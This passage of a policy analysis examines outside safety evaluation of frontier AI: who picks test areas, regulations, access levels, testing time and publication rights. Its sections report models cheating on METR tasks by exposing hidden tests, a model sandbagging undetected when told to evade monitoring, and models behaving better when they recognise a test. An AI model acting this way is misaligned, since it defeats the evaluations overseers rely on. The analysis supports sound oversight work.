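If the developer chooses the areas and knows which two are weak, it can make outside testing useless or much better than a random draw. The chance falls to 0 if it wants a clean result and offers four of the other eight areas, and rises to 1 if it wants outsiders to look hard at the weak areas and offers both.

A reader who sees four clean tests cannot tell whether the test areas were drawn at random or chosen by a developer avoiding its weak ones. A clean result from a random draw is modest evidence of safety, because a model with two flaws would pass only a third of the time. The same result is no evidence if the developer avoided its weak areas, because a flawed model would have passed too.

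If a developer knows that two of ten areas are flawed and chooses which ones get tested, it can keep outside evaluators away from both flaws until they insist on testing a ninth area. Letting the evaluator choose some of the areas can reveal a flaw in fewer tests. If the developer picks two sound areas and the evaluator draws two more at random from the remaining eight, the chance of reaching at least one flaw is 1 − C(6,2)/C(8,2) = 13/28, or about 46%. An evaluator with a good idea of where to look might do better.

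Real cases are less extreme, because a developer can steer outsiders away only from flaws it knows about or suspects. If it has no idea where the flaws are, its choice may be no worse than a random one. But even a company acting in good faith may invite outsiders into areas where good tests already exist, and its own staff have probably looked hardest there. The calculation is not evidence that developers commonly hide flaws this way, but it does mean that an evaluator should disclose who chose the areas.

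### Why the developer might choose well

Developers have honest reasons for wanting to make these choices. The first is their knowledge of the model, which raised the chance to 1 in the example. Staff who have worked with a model for months may have noticed that its answers about virology improved suddenly between two checkpoints. They can ask a virologist to investigate immediately, while a newcomer might spend a short engagement discovering that the model is bad at something else.

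Good evaluators are also scarce. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm Latham & Watkins, warns that ordinary auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. If only a handful of teams can test for a given danger, someone has to decide which models and questions they should prioritize.

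Neither reason requires the developer to make the final choice. It could tell the evaluator what its own tests found and what worries it, then let the evaluator choose. As for scarcity, an evaluator or a government could do the rationing, and could better compare several companies' needs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that only about five frontier laboratories exist. Governments could therefore test the models themselves, which might be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors.

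### What the rules take away

The table covers the main rules and proposals as of early December 2026. The three at the bottom are not law.

| Rule | Evaluator | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Independent, appointed by the developer | Four risks that every signatory must cover, plus others the developer identifies |
| Illinois law | Hired by the developer, with no financial interest on either side | Compliance with the law, including the developer's own framework |
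| White House accord | Hired by the developer | Not fully defined |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff | Standards set by the government |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | An evaluation regime set up by a new federal regulator |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | An evaluation regime set up by a new federal regulator, without binding safety standards |

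#### Europe

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Companies may rely on the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. Under Appendix 3.5, a company that signs the code must have both its own staff and "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test its model.

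The Code limits the developer's choice of risks more than its choice of evaluator. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. But the developer still appoints the evaluator and writes the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

One of the two exemptions lets a company skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must introduce no materially different ways of causing harm, score at most negligibly higher on simple benchmarks, and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. A clearly more capable model should fail these conditions, so the exemption mainly suits minor releases. However, the company makes the comparison itself, and it can use a reference model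 that was on the market before the Code appeared, as long as it knows that model well and has no reasonable grounds to think it unsafe.

The other exemption applies when a company searches for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This requirement is much more demanding than "when available and feasible", since an outsider can check whether a company published a call and who answered it. The European think tank interface argued for making a failed four-week search the only exemption, and for having the EU's AI Office accredit evaluators. Appendix 3.5 includes the search but not the accreditation, so the signatory must find evaluators who meet the Code's criteria.

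#### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires annual outside compliance audits from 2028. California and New York require companies only to describe how they use third parties. In Illinois, the auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings.

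The law also defines the subject of the audit, which is whether the developer has complied with the section requiring it to publish a safety framework and follow it. But the developer writes that framework, including the thresholds for dangerous abilities and the approach to outside testing, so it decides much of what the audit covers. If the developer promises outside tests "as appropriate" and then commissions none, an auditor will have trouble finding a breach.

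The audit covers some things that no test of a model would. The framework must address risks from the company's internal use of its models, and the auditor must assess internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have any real power. Latham & Watkins puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small for companies of this size.

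#### Washington

Six companies have made the White House a similar promise with an earlier deadline. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026, and they have now agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord nonbinding, and Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that it carries no penalty for missing the date.

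The companies are also setting up internal controls to monitor certain "key areas", but nobody has yet fully defined those areas, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). The companies may therefore hire auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should examine.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups critical of voluntary schemes asked the Senate to make independent audits compulsory and to have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. Three proposals now in Congress would do at least part of this. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

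The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would take the most control over testing away from developers. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before release and before internal use, and the models would have to meet government standards. This covers nearly every choice listed at the start of this section, including whether to test models that never go on sale, which pre-deployment testing usually leaves out. However, most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and the quality of testing would depend heavily on the government's staff and independence. CAISI's recent troubles are a reason for caution about both.

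Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, but would leave the testing to independent verification organisations. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act also relies on such organisations. It has no binding federal safety standards, so it would not meet the coalition's first demand.

According to LawAI, a legal research group, an earlier draft from June would have created a regime of verification companies administered by CAISI. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* adds that these companies would have needed a licence and would have audited developers twice a year. Licensing keeps out incompetent auditors, but a developer can still hire the most lenient licensed auditor unless someone else assigns the auditors, for instance at random.

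The July version of the FRONTIER Act could also have weakened existing state regulation. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, that version would have displaced the Illinois law and those of California and New York. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

### Auditing the whole company

In most of these arrangements, evaluators start with a model and examine what it might do. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and his co-authors, proposes starting with the company. It warns of "abstraction errors", in which an evaluator examines one part of a company's work and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, good test results are not evidence that the company guards the model's weights well.

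Auditors would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. They would look at software, computing hardware and how the company makes decisions. They would set their own criteria and could widen the investigation if they found something unexpected. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a friendly auditor. A finding would lapse once the facts behind it changed, which can happen within days with AI systems.

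Because some audits dig much deeper than others, the framework grades them on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels:

- Level 1 corresponds to the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, and their conclusions mostly concern a particular system.
- Level 2 involves more non-public information, less trust in the company's own statements, and a broader look at risks across the company.
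- Level 3 goes further in the same direction, with auditors taking fewer of the company's assumptions for granted.
- Level 4 is deep enough for auditors to rule out deception by the company on anything that matters to the result.

Brundage and his co-authors recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

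The scale would help a reader judge a clean result. In the example of the ten risk areas, a level 1 auditor might have to trust the developer's account of which areas deserved attention, while a level 4 auditor should be able to discover that the developer had kept quiet about two of them.

It is less clear whether anyone could carry out the broader audits soon. Auditing a whole company takes experts in security, corporate governance and several sciences, as well as people who can test models, who are already in short supply. The framework suggests that organisations pool their staff, but spreading the same few people across a whole company may make each part of the audit less thorough. Some of the co-authors also work for bodies that could gain from more auditing, including AVERI, METR and Apollo Research. That is no reason to dismiss the argument, particularly as they are frank about the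 limits of current audits. On their own scale, even the best could not rule out that a company had deceived the auditor about something important.

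## How much access and time outsiders get

An evaluator who tests for the right danger can still miss it, because some faults never show in a model's answers and others take weeks to find. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers decide how much of a model outsiders see. Outsiders often get only black-box access, which lets them send the model prompts and read its answers. White-box access, which lets them examine the model's weights and internal activity, is much rarer. There are several levels of access between the two, and each lets evaluators answer new questions.

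### From the public product to the weights

Anyone can test a model that is already on sale, and that is enough to learn whether its deployed safeguards stop determined misuse. Testers learn much less about what the model could do without those safeguards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that caps on the number of requests can leave testers with too few results for reliable statistics. Customers also already have access to any dangerous capability that testers find.

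A developer can instead offer early access through an API, an interface for software, with the safety filters off. These separate programs block dangerous prompts and answers. If a request for help with a pathogen fails while the filters are on, the tester may not know whether a filter blocked it or the model refused. Turning the filters off lets the tester see how the model would respond to an attacker who had fooled them. Google DeepMind gave outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro this kind of access and nothing deeper, according to a November 2025 indicator from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The indicator relies largely on the companies' own survey answers.

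Even without filters, the model may refuse because its developer trained it to. A "helpful-only" version lacks that training, so if it fails at a dangerous task, it most likely can't do the task. Evaluators can also compare it with the ordinary version to measure the effect of the refusal training. OpenAI gave outside evaluators this kind of access to GPT-5, and xAI did so for Grok-4, by the same indicator.

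The raw chain of thought, which is the model's full written reasoning rather than a summary, helps evaluators explain a score. A model might fail a test because the task was too hard, because it misunderstood the instructions, or because it was holding back. For GPT-5, METR used another AI to review the model's reasoning. The review exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

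Evidence from a model's chain of thought is getting weaker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, though this doesn't show that it does so unprompted. Even so, an evaluator who finds nothing suspicious in Astra's reasoning has learned less than METR did from GPT-5's.

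Evaluators who can fine-tune a model can test what a customer or a thief could get it to do with some extra training, and whether a low-scoring model has an ability that training would bring out. The Alignment Research Center could not fine-tune GPT-4. Developers may also give evaluators log-probabilities, which let them calculate how likely the model is to produce a given piece of text. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who samples 100 answers has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but one with log-probabilities can calculate its likelihood directly.

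Access to activations, the model's internal activity while it works, lets evaluators look for information that doesn't appear in its output. They can check whether the model represents a situation as a test, or suppress that representation and see whether it behaves worse. With the weights as well, they can run almost any experiment the developer could. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model. The best evidence that such access helps therefore comes from models with published weights and from experiments inside companies, such as Anthropic's hidden-objective exercise.

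To answer some questions, evaluators need information about the model rather than deeper access to it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, recall that GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. The drawing looks less impressive given that people have posted many TikZ drawings of animals online, which could have ended up in the training data. An evaluator who can't check the data can't tell whether the model worked out how to draw the unicorn or had seen many similar drawings.

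Information of this kind already supports some of METR's conclusions. In November 2025, METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, partly because there had been no "risk-critical changes" to its architecture or training incentives. METR could hardly have learned that from the model's answers. For GPT-5, OpenAI also attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. Such statements take a company little effort to provide and can rule out some serious misunderstandings, but the evaluator usually cannot check them.

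### Three access levels

"We gave outsiders access" could refer to any of these steps, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels that combine access to the model, information about it, and time.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, with checkpoints, a helpful-only version, raw chain of thought and filters that testers can turn off | System prompt, topics in the training data, safeguards and how well they perform, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
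| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Also deployment settings and a detailed account of how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients (which show how changes inside the model would alter its output) and full access to the filters | Also a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | A release decision that depends on the results |

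The levels are meant to help define "appropriate" access, which the EU's Code of Practice calls for but doesn't define. The Code allows three standards: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match one level to each, though they acknowledge that others may interpret the Code differently. They think frontier companies could provide AL2 access today.

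AL1 requires more than the phrase "black-box access" suggests. It includes every step up to the raw chain of thought, plus four working weeks. According to the Future of Life Institute's figures, OpenAI's outside testers had a helpful-only GPT-5 for at most three weeks, so their access fell short of AL1, the lowest level, on time alone. A company that called its access "AL1" because testers could send prompts to an early model would be misleading readers.

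The labels are not yet used consistently either. A taskforce convened by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, used the three levels in a May 2026 report but moved raw chain of thought up to AL2. Until people agree on the boundaries, a system card would do better to list exactly what outsiders received.

### Apollo's case for looking inside

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that black-box tests are becoming less useful for detecting models that deceive people. The argument starts from evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model with this ability and a willingness to deceive could behave well for evaluators and differently for customers. Sometimes the model mentions in its chain of thought that it may be in a test, and evaluators who can read that reasoning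 will notice. At other times it may recognise the test without mentioning it.

Apollo had already measured the effect on behaviour in a joint project with OpenAI on the model o3. When the researchers removed passages about being in a test from o3's reasoning, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. So o3 behaved better when its reasoning mentioned a test, and a tester who only watched its actions would have underestimated how often it acted covertly. The experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access doesn't allow.

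Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. When Anthropic suppressed internal representations connected with being tested, in both Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common.

Apollo therefore asks for at least raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. It also wants outside evaluators to be able to use any method a company has built to make its model less aware of tests. More generally, it wants outsiders to get access equivalent to what the company's own testers relied on, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it.

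Apollo would benefit from this, since it specialises in testing for deception, but the argument is still strong because much of the evidence comes from a developer with no obvious reason to make its own tests look unreliable. The figures for unspoken awareness deserve more caution, because methods for reading activations are uncertain and nobody has an independent record of what the model recognised to check them against. Outsiders with the same access could at least try other methods and see whether the results were similar.

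Parity, meaning that outside evaluators get the same access as the company's own, seems the most practical of Apollo's requests. It avoids an argument about how much access is adequate, and the company will already have built the tools. One weakness is that a company that never examines its model's internals would owe outsiders no access to them.

### What developers fear

Weights are the most valuable thing a developer could lose. Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars as of early 2025, and anyone who copies the weights gets the model without paying for its training. A thief could also remove the safeguards. Leaked trade secrets could save a rival a great deal of money, since by one estimate better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Even log-probabilities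 can reveal something about a model's size and design.

These are serious reasons, but companies have others that are harder to defend. Bucknall and colleagues note that secrecy about training data can help a company resist copyright claims, and that vagueness about model versions could let it show evaluators one model and sell another. An outsider who is told that access would be "a security risk" can't easily tell whether that is the real reason.

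Evaluators also need to keep some of their questions private. If the questions leak into a model's training data, later scores will measure memory, and some questions about weapons are dangerous in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues define a mutual privacy problem as one in which each side needs something that the other wants to keep secret. The two sides can get round this by trusting each other, and several companies say they keep no record of what outside testers type, but evaluators have little means of checking this.

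#### Which access carries which risk

RUSI's taskforce tried to replace a general fear of access with specific risks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from frontier companies, and Google supported the project. Their matrix rates a risk as high when the attack would be significantly harder without that kind of access, medium when the access helps the attacker in a meaningful way, and low when it contributes only indirectly. Part of the matrix looks like this:

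| Access | Theft of the model | Learning how to rebuild it | Tampering | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | Not applicable | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | High | Medium | Low | High |

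Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access overall, but that every kind carries some risk. Even someone who can only send prompts may discover how to defeat the safeguards, or collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model.

The matrix also puts reading activations and reading weights in the same row. That row is rated high for theft because somebody could copy the weights, but Apollo is asking for activations, which a company can supply through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers. Some risk would remain, because activations can help a skilled attacker reconstruct parts of a model, but this should still be much safer than handing over the weights.

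For each risk, the taskforce lists controls familiar from ordinary computer security. A company could check the evaluators' own security, then have them work in an environment that blocks data exports, with logged sessions and credentials that expire automatically. Charnock and colleagues make similar suggestions and add that other industries already let inspectors see sensitive material in this way. Setting up these controls would take staff time, which a company may be short of just before a release.

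The ratings are expert judgements, and hardly any of the incidents in the report involved evaluators. In the closest case, in 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers its model LLaMA, and the complete weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. This is strong evidence against sending copies to outsiders, but much weaker evidence against letting them work on a model that stays on the developer's machines.

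#### Tests inside secure hardware

A secure enclave could reduce how much of this trust both sides need. It is a computing environment in which the chips encrypt everything in memory, so that even the company running the machine can't read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains how to run a test inside one. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. The developer and the evaluator each check that this fingerprint matches the software they agreed on before the developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads its questions. Each may hide parts of its own code if those parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever side they agreed should receive them.

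In a pilot reported in November 2026, AVERI used this method to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. No model had ever processed the reserved questions, which covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own private set. According to Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, the pilot was the first to use the technique to protect both a company's proprietary frontier-class model and another organisation's closed test. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had used GPT-2, an old public model, and five sample questions.

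The protection was incomplete. AVERI went ahead without being able to inspect all of Google's software, because rewriting it to use only open components would have taken too much work. Google's own services also signed and verified the report containing the fingerprint. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude, but here the cloud provider was also the developer from which AVERI was hiding its questions. AVERI was still much better protected than it would have been with an ordinary API, but it had to trust Google more than "double blind" implies.

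The pilot also left Apollo's problem unsolved, because AVERI saw only the model's outputs. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a design that would give evaluators measurements of a model's internal computations through a standard interface, without showing them the raw weights. A controlled exit would limit how much information could leave. According to the paper, the underlying hardware is ready for use, but somebody still has to build and test the layer that evaluators need. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the same gap between the secure auditing that is possible and what companies have put in place.

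Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing does. If so, the companies could reduce much of the remaining delay, and "we cannot do this securely" should become less convincing over time.

### Days and weeks

Under the EU's Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Outsiders have usually had less. The Future of Life Institute's indicator lists the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had before release: two to three weeks for GPT-5, three to five for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more than five for Grok-4. Other evaluators of the same models may have had much less time. xAI did not name its evaluators, so the Grok-4 figure is hard to check.

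System cards and METR's reports give more detail on particular engagements. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the published figures up to April 2026.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
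| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access 7 days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
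| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

miclchen compiled the list with Claude, spot-checked it, and advises readers to consult the originals. The Future of Life Institute's figures agree with it on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many companies publish no durations, so the list may not be typical of the industry. Nor is every day of access a day of testing, since evaluators have to connect their tools, check results and write them up before the launch.

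In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days for safety tests that had once taken months. The published figures partly fit this. OpenAI's red teamers began work on versions of GPT-4o about ten weeks before its release in May 2024, whereas METR had a week with GPT-4.5. But the red teamers were trying out a series of versions, which is a different job from METR's. METR also had only six days with o1-preview, well before the newspaper's story, and three weeks with GPT-5 after it. Very short tests were common, but the figures for outsiders don't show a steady decline.

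A short deadline can limit what an outside evaluator reports, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, ahead of a release on 5 February. It expected to need a significant amount of time to develop the necessary experiments, and declined to give a formal assessment. This was more honest than a hurried clean result, but the public learned much less about the model from Apollo than it could have.

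The UK AI Security Institute reportedly had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its launch, though similar American organisations did, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

#### What an extra week is worth

If a model has one serious flaw and each working day of testing has an independent 5% chance of exposing it, the chance of finding it within n days is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 23% after 5 days, 54% after 15 and 94% after 55. The 20 business days in the EU's Code would give 64%.

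If an evaluator's access cannot reveal a flaw, the chance of finding it is zero, however many days the evaluator has. An evaluator who can only read answers might spend a year with a model that conceals its aims perfectly and still find nothing.

Treating the days as independent overstates the evaluator's chance of success. A team that has failed for two weeks may be using methods that don't suit the flaw, and it will probably fail again the next day if it keeps using them. We can allow for this by assuming a 50% chance that the evaluator has the right kind of access. If so, the chance of success is 10% each day; otherwise it is zero. The average chance on the first day is still 5%, but the later results are very different.

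| Working days | 5% every day | Even chance of 10% a day or nothing | Flaw invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 20% | 0% |
| 15 | 54% | 40% | 0% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% | 0% |
| 55 | 94% | 50% | 0% |

Under the second assumption, going from 20 days to 55 adds only 6 percentage points, and no amount of time gets the evaluator past 50%. Better access would help more. But extra time is valuable under either assumption for an evaluator who has only 5 days.

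The calculation could also be too pessimistic about long tests, because evaluators learn as they go. Charnock and colleagues note that teams with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. If a flaw only shows up in a test that takes three weeks to build, the first 15 working days reveal nothing about it and the sixteenth may reveal a lot. Dangers involving many AI agents, long tasks or memory may be like this. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a compulsory wait before companies deploy a new model internally, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90, partly because such problems are slow to appear.

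Longer tests cause delay, and they may also produce thorough results about a version that nobody will use, because the developer may keep changing the model during the four weeks of testing. Testing only the final version avoids this but leaves out everything that happened earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development, and that outsiders therefore need the kind of access employees have.

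### When the measurement fails

METR had fairly good access by the standards of the time when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but it did not trust any of the numbers the test produced. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up its own coding agent. It also answered questions about the model and told METR about incidents inside the company, under a non-disclosure agreement that let OpenAI review what METR published.

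METR set out to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task that it can complete half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In some tasks it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests for its final answer. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs, as METR reported:

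| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring honest work. But its figure of 11.3 hours could be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it properly. Counting cheating as success gives 270 hours, but this credits the model with work it didn't do and is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the resulting interval runs from under two working days to more than five working years. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust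 measurement.

More days with the same tasks would probably not have solved this. METR needed longer tasks that the model could not cheat on, and perhaps different instructions, because it believes the wording of tasks and prompts also affects how often models cheat.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. METR could not settle the question with its own measurement, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That is reasonable, and the conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on evidence from the company whose model was being tested.

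The chain of thought and the reports of internal incidents were more useful for judging whether OpenAI could detect misbehaviour. They showed that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and METR found this somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed to behave much better, since training might have taught it to avoid detection. METR thinks that finding out whether such a model had really improved or had only learned to hide its misbehaviour would take deep access to the company's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-deployment test does not provide.

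## What outsiders may publish

An evaluator with deep access to a company will learn things the company wants to keep private, so the two must agree on what the evaluator may publish. METR is the best source on these agreements because it usually describes them next to its findings. Three of its engagements in 2026 had quite different terms. In the latest, METR saw a great deal of Anthropic's internal data but could not publish most of the evidence that had the greatest influence on its views.

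### Secrecy, redaction, approval and withdrawal

People tend to speak of "confidentiality" as one thing, but a developer can hold four separate rights over an evaluator's work.

The most common restriction is a non-disclosure agreement, in which the evaluator promises not to reveal what the company tells it in confidence. Readers can check claims that rest on public evidence, such as a test that others can repeat once the model is on sale, but they have to take the rest on trust. The agreement also affects what evaluators can say outside their reports. Under its confidentiality policy as of February 2026, METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even with colleagues who know whose model it is. Staff should not confirm that they lack access to something, because a listener could then work out by elimination what they do have access to. Except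 in official communications, they should also avoid saying, for example, that no lab has a model anywhere near able to do a given task. Evaluators who have seen the most advanced models may therefore be less free to discuss the state of AI than people who haven't.

A redaction right lets the developer remove information from the evaluator's publication. Marking the gaps shows readers that something is missing and roughly what it concerned; otherwise they can't tell a report that has lost half its evidence from one that was short to begin with.

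A developer with a right of approval can hold back an evaluator's entire report until it is satisfied with the text. The developer may only want to protect a trade secret, but it could also object to a conclusion or the tone. Readers see only the version that both sides accepted.

Finally, a developer may be able to withdraw from the engagement before anything is published. If the evaluator is free to disclose the withdrawal, readers can draw their own conclusions. Otherwise, they never find out that the developer took part.

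The right to block a report and the right to change it do different kinds of damage. If a developer can block a report but can't change it, and the evaluator is honest, a reassuring report is as believable as it would be without the right to block, but the public may never see the bad news. Once the developer can change the text, the reassuring report becomes suspect too.

If companies can quietly withdraw from a report before publication, the report can mislead readers even when every sentence in it is true. For example, an evaluator might find a serious problem at four of ten companies, and two of those four might then withdraw. The published report would cover eight companies and describe problems at two, so readers would put the rate at 25%, although the evaluator found 40%.

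### OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5.6 Sol report

METR could publish its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol only after OpenAI's communications and legal staff had reviewed and approved it. The two had an informal understanding that the reviewers would look for confidential information and would not judge METR's conclusions about risk. OpenAI seems to have kept to this. METR writes that the review did not lead it to change its conclusions or tone, or to make any other change it considered problematic. METR could also publish any part of the evaluation that depended only on information that had since become public.

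OpenAI had much more legal power over what METR published than it used. It could block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR had relied on test scores and incident reports that OpenAI shared. METR's conclusions were fairly reassuring, so OpenAI had little reason to block them. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have kept to the informal understanding if the conclusions had been alarming.

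METR warned readers that, because of OpenAI's legal right, they should not interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". But it also defended the arrangement. It thinks developers should be able to share technical details with outsiders in confidence, and that it is "very reasonable" for developers to check a report for accidental leaks. It also wanted to try out the mechanics of outside testing before adding the friction of formal oversight, which seems a fair way to run an experiment. However, METR put the explanation in a footnote, which many people who hear that METR evaluated the model will never read.

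### Four companies and a silent exit

A month earlier, METR had published its *Frontier Risk Report* on better terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report on the industry that left out the withheld information. None of the four companies had a right to approve this report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response, for accuracy or to add information.

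In May, OpenAI accepted a publication it had no right to approve, but in June it kept the right to approve what was published about its own model, so evaluators' freedom to publish has not grown steadily with each engagement.

Any company could also leave the exercise silently, for any reason, until it approved the release of some of its non-public information. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether a fifth started and left. Each company could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admits was subjective. It says the companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not flag these removals.

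METR also restrained itself. It writes that its dependence on good working relationships with the companies affected the design of the exercise, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for challenging a redaction. It tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies on capability or safety, so readers won't learn which is the most careless. In some cases it dropped an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

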